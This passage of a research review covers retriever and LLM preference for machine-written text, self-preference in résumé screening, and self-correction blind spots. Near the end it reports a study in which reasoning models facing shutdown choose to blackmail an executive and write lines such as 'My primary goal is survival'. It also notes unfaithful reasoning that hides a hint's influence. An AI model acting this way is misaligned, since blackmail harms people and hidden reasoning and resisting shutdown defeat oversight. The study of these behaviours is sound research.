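Suppose, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of the relevant ones are polished but only 40% of the negatives are. The ideal score then gives polished passages a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and other passages a penalty of the same size. Both disappear if the style is equally common in the two groups.

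Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. Hard negatives are passages that a search method ranks highly for a query but that nobody has marked as relevant.

| Negatives | Average preference | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus hard negatives from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
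| Only hard negatives from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Only hard negatives relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The preference for machine text was weak whenever the negatives were relevant to some query, and so similar in style to the positives. The last row shows that difficult negatives alone don't produce the bias. This is the best causal evidence in the three studies, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the bias changed with it. It doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, though, since the two kinds of negatives differ in many ways. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) argues similarly that retrievers learn which document properties correlate with relevance labels, and that this can make some relevant documents harder to find.

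Length explains part of the bias. The rewrites in *Cocktail* are usually shorter than the originals, and retrievers tend to favour short passages. When Huang and colleagues used longer rewrites, the preference for machine text shrank but remained in 64 of the 70 combinations. The preference also appeared in all 25 combinations tested with rewrites by a newer model, Qwen3-32B.

They also proposed a correction that removes the part of each document's embedding that lies along the average difference between machine and human text. It left 51% of the original bias, compared with 65% for CDC. This correction, too, would reduce the bias whatever caused it.

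The two studies from 2026 found opposite preferences in retrievers trained on Natural Questions data. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on human Wikipedia passages from NQ320K, which is derived from Natural Questions, and all four came to favour human text on that collection. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever that its developers had trained only on Natural Questions, and it favoured machine text on all 14 collections. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers may have favoured human text because some of the human passages in the test were in their training data. That would also explain why training on the rewrites pushed most of them towards machine text. The choice of negatives could matter too.

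### Whose perplexity, and which comparison?

The studies used different models to measure perplexity and compared different things. The table's first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, the third from Xion and Nejdl, and the fourth from Huang and colleagues.

| Perplexity under | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rewrites at different temperatures | Correlation with score below −0.8 |
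| BERT | Average human and average machine document | Negative effect in 16 of 18 cases |
| The retriever's own encoder | Human passage and its own rewrite | Agreement mostly near or below 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Single documents on all subjects | Correlation with score of −0.02 to −0.03 |

The first and last rows are consistent. Averaging over many documents cancels out most other causes of variation in scores, so a very weak effect on single documents can still produce a strong correlation between averages. In the last row, perplexity accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, but those documents cover every subject, and most of the variation comes from whether they fit the query at all. Among documents with the same meaning, a small scoring advantage for predictable text could decide which one ranks first.

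Perplexity tests different claims depending on which model computes it. Under an outside model, it roughly measures how fluent and conventional a text is. A retriever could learn from relevance labels to reward fluent text even if that text doesn't have especially low perplexity under its own encoder. Perplexity under the retriever's own encoder tests whether the retriever favours text that is familiar to it, which is closer to what Wataoka and colleagues proposed for judges. Xion and Nejdl's result counts against the claim that retrievers favour familiar text, but leaves open whether they favour fluent text.

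Both sides could be partly right. Supervised training could lead retrievers to score polished writing higher, and low perplexity could be one sign of polish. In that case, Wang and colleagues would be right that predictable documents tend to score higher, but wrong that the effect is inherent in retrievers built on language models. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that low perplexity is the only reason machine-written documents score higher.

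None of the three studies reports whether the difference in BERT's perplexity between a passage and its own rewrite predicts the difference in their retrieval scores, which would be the most useful comparison. Researchers could calculate this from the existing collections, using the same retriever before and after supervised training. If the link appeared only after training, perplexity would be part of what the retriever learns from relevance labels. If it never appeared, retrievers would be responding to some other feature of machine text.

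## Do models believe and choose machine-written text over human text?

A search system ranks documents, and a language model may then read the top results to recommend a product, shortlist a job applicant or answer a question. The model can choose the option that a machine-written text describes, or it can accept what the text claims. A shopper can pick the product with the better advertisement without believing the advertisement, so a model's choice doesn't necessarily show that it accepts the text's claims.

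### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested models' choices using 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a human-written product description, abstract or plot summary, and five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote another. The same models then read the human text and one machine text, in both orders, and recommended one of the two items.

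The models wrote each product description from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, and each abstract from the rest of the paper. They wrote the film summaries from memory, given only the title and year, so these may differ from the human summaries in content as well as style.

Laurito and colleagues define bias as how much more often models choose machine text than people do. To measure people's preferences, they had 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, choose between human texts and texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without knowing who had written them.

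| Item | Machine text by | Chosen by people (%) | Chosen by models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human rates are rough because there were few assistants and they could answer that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The counts in an earlier version, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), show that the "no preference" answers stayed in the total, which lowers the human rates. Without them, the assistants' rate in that version rises from 60% to 65% for GPT-4's abstracts and from 29% to 34% for GPT-3.5's product descriptions. This narrows the gap for papers noticeably but makes little difference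 to the larger gap for products.

The earlier version also reports how often each model chose the machine text, and the table shows the rates for six of them.

| Model choosing | Products, GPT-3.5 text (%) | Products, GPT-4 text (%) | Papers, GPT-3.5 text (%) | Papers, GPT-4 text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 89 | 52 | 70 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 88 | 60 | 77 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 79 | 95 | 67 | 82 |
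| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 89 | 54 | 82 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 64 | 83 | 64 | 79 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 52 | 53 | 50 | 52 |

Only the smallest model had almost no preference. The product descriptions in this table came from a prompt that asked for attractive text, and some of them exaggerated. But a second prompt without that request made little difference, and every model except the smallest still chose GPT-4's descriptions 79% to 96% of the time.

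### How the order of the texts hides a preference

Some of these models often chose whichever text came first. When the machine text was GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 70B picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from favouring human or machine text, but the habit still pulls the result towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content and chooses the machine text in 90% of the rest. Its measured preference for machine text would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

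Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the study's public data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, presentation order decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Excluding those items changed a model's measured preference by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The rates in the tables therefore probably understate the preference on items where the model responded to the text.

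### Own text and other models' text

Żatuchin also used the data to test whether each model favoured its own writing over other models' writing. Some models write more attractive text than others, and some choose machine text more often, whichever model wrote it. After allowing for both differences, he measured how much more often a model chose the machine text when it had written that text. To see how large a difference chance could produce, he paired the choosing models with the writing models in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the difference each time.

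The own-text advantage was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The combined advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had about a 97% chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points, so any real advantage is probably smaller. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, notes that the question bears on his business.

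This result counts against the simplest form of the perplexity account, which predicts that a model will favour its own text. GPT-3.5 is especially hard to explain this way, because it chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than its own (89% against 74%). A broader form of the account could still be right, in which all five models prefer machine-written text because they find it more predictable than human text. GPT-4's descriptions might also be more persuasive. Measuring the perplexity of each text under each choosing model would help settle this.

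In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) argued that the models in the study might be responding to style or to real differences in quality, and not to the author's identity. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, who ran the study, answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that professionals often write product descriptions, and that research assistants had judged the same texts. They accepted that the cause might be a "halo effect", in which a familiar AI style improves the model's opinion of the product, but they still regard this as a mistake because the style of a description is poor evidence about the product.

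### Résumés

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied hiring, where both applicants and employers already use language models. They took 2,245 résumés written before such tools were common and removed the short summary at the top of each one. Nine models then wrote new summaries from the rest of the résumé. Each model compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger. It saw only the two summaries, in random order, with no job description.

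In the version from June 2026, the headline result is a bias of 67% to 82% in the five larger models. This isn't the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own summary. If *p* is the probability that it chooses its own, the bias is

bias = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

GPT-4o's bias of 82% therefore means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. A bias of 67% corresponds to about 84% and 16%. Xu and colleagues had reported a range of 68% to 92% in a conference abstract in October 2025.

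The figures come from a regression that holds constant measurable features of the two summaries, including length, long words, emotional tone, types of words used, and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Before these adjustments, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with biases from 26% to 98%. Afterwards, the bias was 28% for Mistral 7B and 12% for Llama 3.2 3B, while Llama 3.2 1B did not favour its own summaries.

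These features measure quality only partly, because two summaries can match on all of them while one is much clearer. So Xu and colleagues also had 18 people judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written ones. In another test, the models only polished the human summaries, as many applicants ask them to do. The preference shrank but remained in most models, so it doesn't depend on the model choosing which facts to include.

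When both summaries came from models, the results were much less consistent. After the adjustments for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those by Llama (15.5%) and GPT-4o (12%), but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own, and Llama showed little preference. When human judgements were the standard of quality, none of these three models significantly favoured its own text over another model's. As with products, most of the effect is a preference for machine text over human text.

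Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model received ten résumés and picked four for interview. Five had human-written summaries, and the other five described the same candidates with summaries written by that model. Across occupations, the machine versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The 60% could be a relative increase, which would give the machine versions about 2.5 of the four places, or a difference in probability, like the earlier figures, which would give them 3.5. Real applicants don't compete against reworded copies of themselves, and real employers have a particular job in mind, so neither number predicts actual hiring outcomes.

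The researchers tried two ways to reduce the bias. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they took a majority vote among the large model and two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The table shows the bias in percentage points.

| Model choosing | No correction | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
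| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote seems to work better, but much of its effect could be noise. Suppose the two small models choose at random. Half the time they disagree and the large model decides. A quarter of the time they both choose the machine summary, and a quarter of the time the human one. If the large model chooses the machine summary with probability *p*, the panel chooses it with probability 0.25 + 0.5*p*, which halves the bias. GPT-4o's 82 points would fall to 41 without any improvement in judgement. The panel would also lose some of any skill the large model had at picking the better summary.

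### When two passages disagree

Questions with a right answer come closer to testing belief than product recommendations do. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested four then-current models on such questions in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*.

For each question, Tan and colleagues took the best Wikipedia passage a search system found and had a model write a passage of about the same length. The model answered the question from each passage alone. They kept only the questions where each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one of the two answers was right. Then they gave the model both passages in random order. The table shows how often the model answered correctly on questions from the Natural Questions collection when it had written one of the passages.

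| Model | Only the machine passage was right (%) | Only the retrieved passage was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from the retrieved passage alone. Adding a wrong passage that the model had written itself changed most of those answers. Poor search results weren't the main reason, since Llama 2 7B did nearly the same when people had marked the retrieved passage as containing the answer.

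Tan and colleagues tested whether the models followed the machine passage because it repeated the answer they would have given without it. They selected questions where the model's answer without any passage differed from both passages' answers. GPT-3.5 still gave its own passage's answer 68% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 13% and its original answer 1%. Agreement with the model's first answer therefore can't explain the result. But the machine passage's answer could still have been the model's second choice, and so more plausible to it than the retrieved one.

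The models' preference for machine passages was more clearly linked to similarity to the question. Machine passages shared more words with the question than human passages did, and the models followed them more often when this difference was larger. This evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers found it hard to produce machine passages that answered a question without resembling it.

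They could, however, change how complete the passages were. Search systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, while a model writes a passage with a beginning and an end. Tan and colleagues had the models write longer passages, then cut these to the usual length. They used only questions to which all versions were about equally similar. The table converts their scores into the machine passage's share of all answers that followed either passage. The machine passage was wrong in every case.

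| Machine passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions (%) | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions (%) | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA (%) | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88 | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 74 | 63 | 79 | 64 |
| Cut at any point | 74 | 61 | 78 | 64 |

How complete the content is explains much of the preference in three of the four columns, and broken sentences add almost nothing to that explanation. Even the cut passages won most of the time, so something else also matters.

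Tan and colleagues' three explanations didn't include perplexity. Perplexity could overlap with similarity, because a passage that repeats words from the question is easier to predict once the model has read the question. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to vary one while holding the other constant.

The models also followed passages by other models. When Żatuchin reanalysed these scores, the machine passage won about 80% of the time if the answering model had written it, 78% if another model from the same family had, and 70% if an unrelated model had. Unlike in the product data, the preference was somewhat stronger for text from the model's own family.

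Tan and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here that models find machine-written text more credible, in the limited sense that such text changes their answers more than human text does. But the experiment used four models from 2023, and part of the effect comes from how search systems cut up documents.

More recent results suggest that the content of a passage matters more than its source. Chen, Jin and colleagues found in 2025, according to Żatuchin, that models favoured their own text when asked about style but not when they used passages to answer factual questions. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines*, Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026) rewrote or shortened the same retrieved documents with and without language models. When the versions kept the answer equally often, machine authorship didn't predict how accurately a model answered. Whether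 a version kept the answer also explained apparent preferences for text from the same model family. This is reassuring for systems that summarise documents before answering, but the study didn't repeat Tan and colleagues' test, in which two passages contradict each other.

A fact-checking test of whether models find machine wording more credible must include both true and false claims in both human and machine wording. Suppose a model accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones when people have worded them. If machine wording raises these rates to 90% and 30%, it makes the model more likely to accept a claim whether or not it is true. If the rates become 90% and 10%, machine wording helps the model tell true claims from false ones. A study that used only true claims would find the same 10-point rise in both cases.

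### When the text carries a label

The models in the experiments so far weren't told who had written each text. Telling them can reverse their preference. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain story in each style. Then 556 people and 13 models picked the version that better matched each style, with no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In a second study, 14 models judged versions written by all 14 models. The table shows how often the judges chose the machine-written version.

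| Judges and machine text | No labels (%) | Correct labels (%) | Swapped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4's versions | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |
| 14 models, versions by all 14 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 |

Both people and models favoured whichever version was labelled as human-written. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models showed the effect, which remained with plain labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and even when the label described an "award-winning AI".

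The label also changed how the models applied a simple rule. One of the styles bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained it nine times. The models chose that attempt 29% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. But people chose it less often with the human label, 39% of the time with the AI label and 18% with the human one.

When the texts were unlabelled, the 13 models had no preference for GPT-4's versions, and people chose those versions slightly more often than the models did. The preference that Laurito and colleagues found therefore doesn't extend to every kind of text. Queneau's versions are deliberately strange, which may suit a test of style, and the models may also have been trained on them.

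Labels have a much smaller effect on whether models agree with a statement. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics and rate their agreement with each one under ten descriptions of its source. With no source given, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

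The word "LLM" doesn't fully explain these small changes, since attributing the statements to "a person" also lowered agreement slightly in the first three models and raised it in o3-mini. Nationality mattered far more. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points when the source was "a person from China", and by 24 points on international politics. A label can also change what the model assesses. In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", because it treated the opposite view as the one a Chinese person would hold.

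This study comes closer to measuring belief than a test in which models choose between two products. But all 4,800 statements were machine-written, so it can't show whether models agree more with machine text than with human text.

### Why a preference and an aversion can coexist

A text's wording and its label can affect a judge's choice in opposite directions. In the first study by Haverals and Martin, swapping the labels multiplied the 13 models' odds of choosing the machine version by 4.2. If correct and swapped labels contribute equally to that change, we estimate that a correct label roughly halves the odds compared with no label.

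If correct labels also halved the odds of choosing machine-written text in the study by Laurito and colleagues, the rate at which models chose GPT-4's product descriptions would fall from 89% (odds of about 8 to 1) to 80% (4 to 1). For GPT-4's film summaries, the rate would fall from 70% to about 53%, which would nearly remove the preference. Labels may have less effect on shopping advice than on literary judgements, where the idea that machines lack creativity is common.

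Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this aversion from text that criticises AI writing, and from training that rewards agreement with human judgements. Neither source would necessarily teach a model to dislike the style of machine writing when the text isn't labelled as machine-written. Post-training could even teach a model to prefer that style, by rewarding polished and well-organised answers.

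The label effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that models favour machine text out of something like loyalty to other AIs. If a model chose a description because it had worked out that an AI wrote it, labelling it as AI-written should not make the model less likely to choose it. The models more likely respond to features of the text without classifying its author.

A model's preference for its own text could still be different from a preference for AI text in general. In the label test by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred its own news summaries more strongly when labels correctly named it as the author. But three of the four models in Germani and Spitale's study agreed less with statements they were told they had written. Labels also don't test whether models implicitly recognise their own text.

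Xu and colleagues describe their instruction to ignore authorship as a way to disrupt self-recognition. The label experiments make that explanation less convincing. If the models had inferred that an AI wrote one of the summaries, and reacted as they do to an AI label, ignoring the author should have made them choose that summary more often, but they chose it less often. The instruction may have worked by making them pay less attention to polish. Asking the models which summaries they thought were their own, with and without the instruction, would help test this.

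## How does familiarity with its own words affect a model's reasoning?

A model that works through a problem step by step also reads machine-written text, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next one. So it usually reasons from words to which it assigned a high probability. Its mistakes become part of the input too, and nothing marks them as mistakes.

This loop can do harm in three ways. After an early mistake, the model may write further claims that fit it. The model may also leave the mistake uncorrected, even though it could recognise the same mistake elsewhere. And it may ignore an inserted sentence that would redirect its reasoning. If models are more likely to accept text that is predictable to them, low perplexity could cause all three problems, but each has other possible causes.

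### Errors that build on an early answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. In the first set, the models had to decide whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. In the second, they had to decide whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. In the third, they had to decide whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The correct answer in the second and third sets was always no.

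The models began with "yes" or "no" at least 95% of the time. These questions take several steps to work out, and a model can't complete those steps before its first token, so that token was often wrong. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%.

After a wrong answer, the models made up a justification. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and then wrote that it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When asked about their own false claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%. These percentages cover only false claims, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also raise them.

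The false claims show that a statement can be predictable to a model without the model treating it as true. Once GPT-4 has written that a prime number isn't prime, a pair of factors is the obvious continuation, so it is likely to give a false pair. The same claim is improbable as an answer to a direct question, because there it doesn't follow the "no" that made it predictable.

When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the models got every senator question right and made far fewer errors on the other two sets. But in 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

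In long tasks, newer models' past errors can also lead them to make more, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". Keeping only the most recent turns in the input helped Gemma 3 12B stay accurate for longer, but this is possible only when a task doesn't depend on older turns. Telling models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises tests by Sinha and colleagues on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models showed the effect too, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

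A model can also carry over a choice that no longer suits the task. In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a user asked a model to replace one method of plotting data with another. When the model could see its earlier reply, it kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. In real conversations, models often replied about as well when the researchers removed much of the conversation history.

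Removing a model's old replies takes away its errors, its wording and its earlier choices all at once. The resulting improvement therefore doesn't show that familiar wording had harmed the model's reasoning.

### The same error in another turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears to be their own. In one condition, the error was prefilled at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 models without long reasoning.

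| Type of problem | Error in model's turn (%) | Error in user's turn (%) | Error in model's turn, followed by "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 50 | 91 | 96 |
| School maths | 18 | 88 | 80 |
| Harder maths | 20 | 62 | 50 |

Tsui calls the difference the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

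For the school maths averages, this is 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Across all models and problems, the average was 64.5%.

The models hadn't written these errors. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote the faulty steps in the school maths problems. The words were also identical in both conditions, so a recognisable personal style can't explain the difference.

Moving the error from the user's message to the model's own turn also changes what the model has to do next. It must reply to a user's message, but it can stop after its own answer, as one model did after "The answer is 3". Adding "Wait" makes stopping there unnatural, which may be partly why the word reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the role attached to a text from its position in the conversation.

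Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data. In the datasets he examined for ordinary assistants, most examples contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning from such a dataset. On school maths problems with an error in the model's own turn, its accuracy rose from 2% to 36%, although fewer than 2% of the training examples were about maths.

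Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of these errors, and some of those corrections may have come simply from having a second try. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't show how many of its real mistakes a model could correct.

This is far below the 87% that GPT-4 achieved in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But GPT-4 was much larger, and it only had to check one specific claim, such as whether 13 divides a number. Tsui's models had to find the error in a whole solution and then solve the problem. A model can therefore be good at rejecting a false claim that someone points out and still be poor at finding its own mistakes.

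Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was right on 92% of the school maths problems when the error was in its own turn and 89% when it was in the user's. Qwen3-14B averaged 12% across the three types of problem with its reasoning mode off and 84% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the reasoning mode off raised its score to 87%, so the model already had much of the ability it had seemed to lack.

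### Does the role matter more than the probability?

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of roles more directly. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept only the problems where the model went on without correcting it. They then told the model to check its reasoning and, in some runs, repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a "memory" block in the system message.

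The table shows how often some of the tested models explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The last two are reasoning models.

| Model and task | Only in own reasoning (%) | Repeated in user's message (%) | Repeated in memory block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17 | 43 | 70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0 | 60 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53 | 93 | 93 |
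| GPT-OSS-20B, maths | 77 | 93 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, maths | 53 | 50 | 83 |

Each figure comes from only 30 problems, and the increases for GPT-OSS-20B could be due to chance. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1 identified every error in every condition.

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, which could explain the increase even if the claim's role had no effect. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 7 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B, putting the repeated claim in brackets or other markers that didn't assign it a role raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, compared with 53 for the memory block. So setting the claim apart from other text accounts for some of the effect, and the role accounts for more.

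Chen and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, but it doesn't easily explain their result. A model that can multiply should assign a low probability to 5 × 16 = 96, yet these models didn't criticise it in their own reasoning. Repeating the claim should make it more predictable, because language models are good at continuing a phrase they have already seen. If models criticised predictable claims less, they should have criticised the repeated claim less.

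However, the role had much less effect on the final answers. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and repeating the claim under another role didn't significantly change how often they were right. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction training teaches models to respond to other people's claims but not to identify and reject a claim in their own reasoning. That would explain why the models didn't criticise the claim there, without assuming any attachment to the text.

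Using the method Ackerman and Panickssery used for authorship, Tsui found a direction in a model's activations that tracks the role and may cause the role effect. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the user's side raised its accuracy on school maths from 2% to 26%, while an equally large shift in a random direction did nothing. The model scored 65% when the error was actually in the user's turn, so the shift recovered only part of the difference. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, which suggests "Wait" works in another way.

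A model's judgement of a text may depend on whether it wrote the text, as well as on the role in which the text appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than in a user's, especially if they had produced it. Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference, and letting it reason for longer didn't reliably reduce the bias.

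This is the best evidence here that a model's own text matters as well as its role. Shared mistakes can't easily explain the result, because the same model rated the same work in both positions and would make the same mistakes in each. Low perplexity could explain why the role effect is stronger for a model's own work, but so could recognition or a closer fit between the work and the conversation.

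The practical advice is the same whichever of these explanations is right. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where the model receives it as outside input. This removes the role effect but not any blind spots caused by the model's lack of knowledge.

### Sentences inserted into a model's reasoning

If models rely on predictable text, they should respond less to inserted sentences that they wouldn't have written themselves. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 examples of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They also used a scenario about whistleblowing and a set of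 maths problems.

They then inserted sentences that might change the model's course, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, which they call resampling, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept the ones with the intended meaning.

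Resampled sentences had much larger effects on the final decision than the other sentences, whose effects were mostly close to zero. In some cases, resampled sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. The next table shows what happened immediately after the insertion. In the remaining cases, the model responded to the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail, ignored (%) | Blackmail, plan changed (%) | Whistleblowing, ignored (%) | Whistleblowing, plan changed (%) | Maths, ignored (%) | Maths, plan changed (%) |
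|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, different run | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Same model, resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences from other sources. But sentences from every source changed the immediate plan about equally often, so most of the difference must come from whether the change lasted. An off-policy sentence may redirect the reasoning briefly before the model returns to its old plan.

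In maths, by contrast, models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on the surrounding text than a comment on a strategy does.

Sentences from the same model in a different run were about as weak as those from another model. This counts against the idea that a model responds to its own general style. A sentence's effect seems to depend on whether it fits the reasoning at that point.

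A sentence that fits its context is usually predictable, so its low perplexity may not be what makes it effective. A model continues from the tokens in its context, so a given sentence at a given point has the same effect whether the model or a person wrote it. Resampled sentences must therefore work better than handwritten ones because they contain different words, appear at different points, or both. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" responds directly to the plan just before it, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear almost anywhere and doesn't make clear what is in doubt.

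The choice of positions could also exaggerate the difference between handwritten and resampled doubts. Suppose the model's decision is still open at half of the tested positions and settled at the other half, and that an expression of doubt reduces blackmail by 50 percentage points at the open positions and by 5 at the settled ones. Handwritten doubts, inserted equally often at both, would reduce blackmail by an average of 27.5 percentage points. Resampled doubts occur only where the model generates them. If it does so in 20% of samples at open positions but only 1% at settled ones, their average effect would be about 48 percentage points. Resampled doubts would then look much stronger, even though both kinds have the same effect at any given position.

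Macar and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of probability from that of resampling. They gave an AI agent access to token probabilities and had it write sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, which is evidence against a simple effect of token probability. However, the agent's sentences may have been less predictable or less relevant than the resampled ones.

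The same study also found that a model's own words don't always influence it. The models wrote sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", but these had almost no effect on whether they chose blackmail. When the researchers removed such a sentence and resampled, its content usually disappeared after a few attempts. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

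A model can also follow reasoning that it wouldn't have produced in the same context. Macar and colleagues gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 cases where the hint changed the model's answer but its reasoning never mentioned the hint. Then they removed the hint and had the model continue from portions of that reasoning of increasing length. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the portions got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

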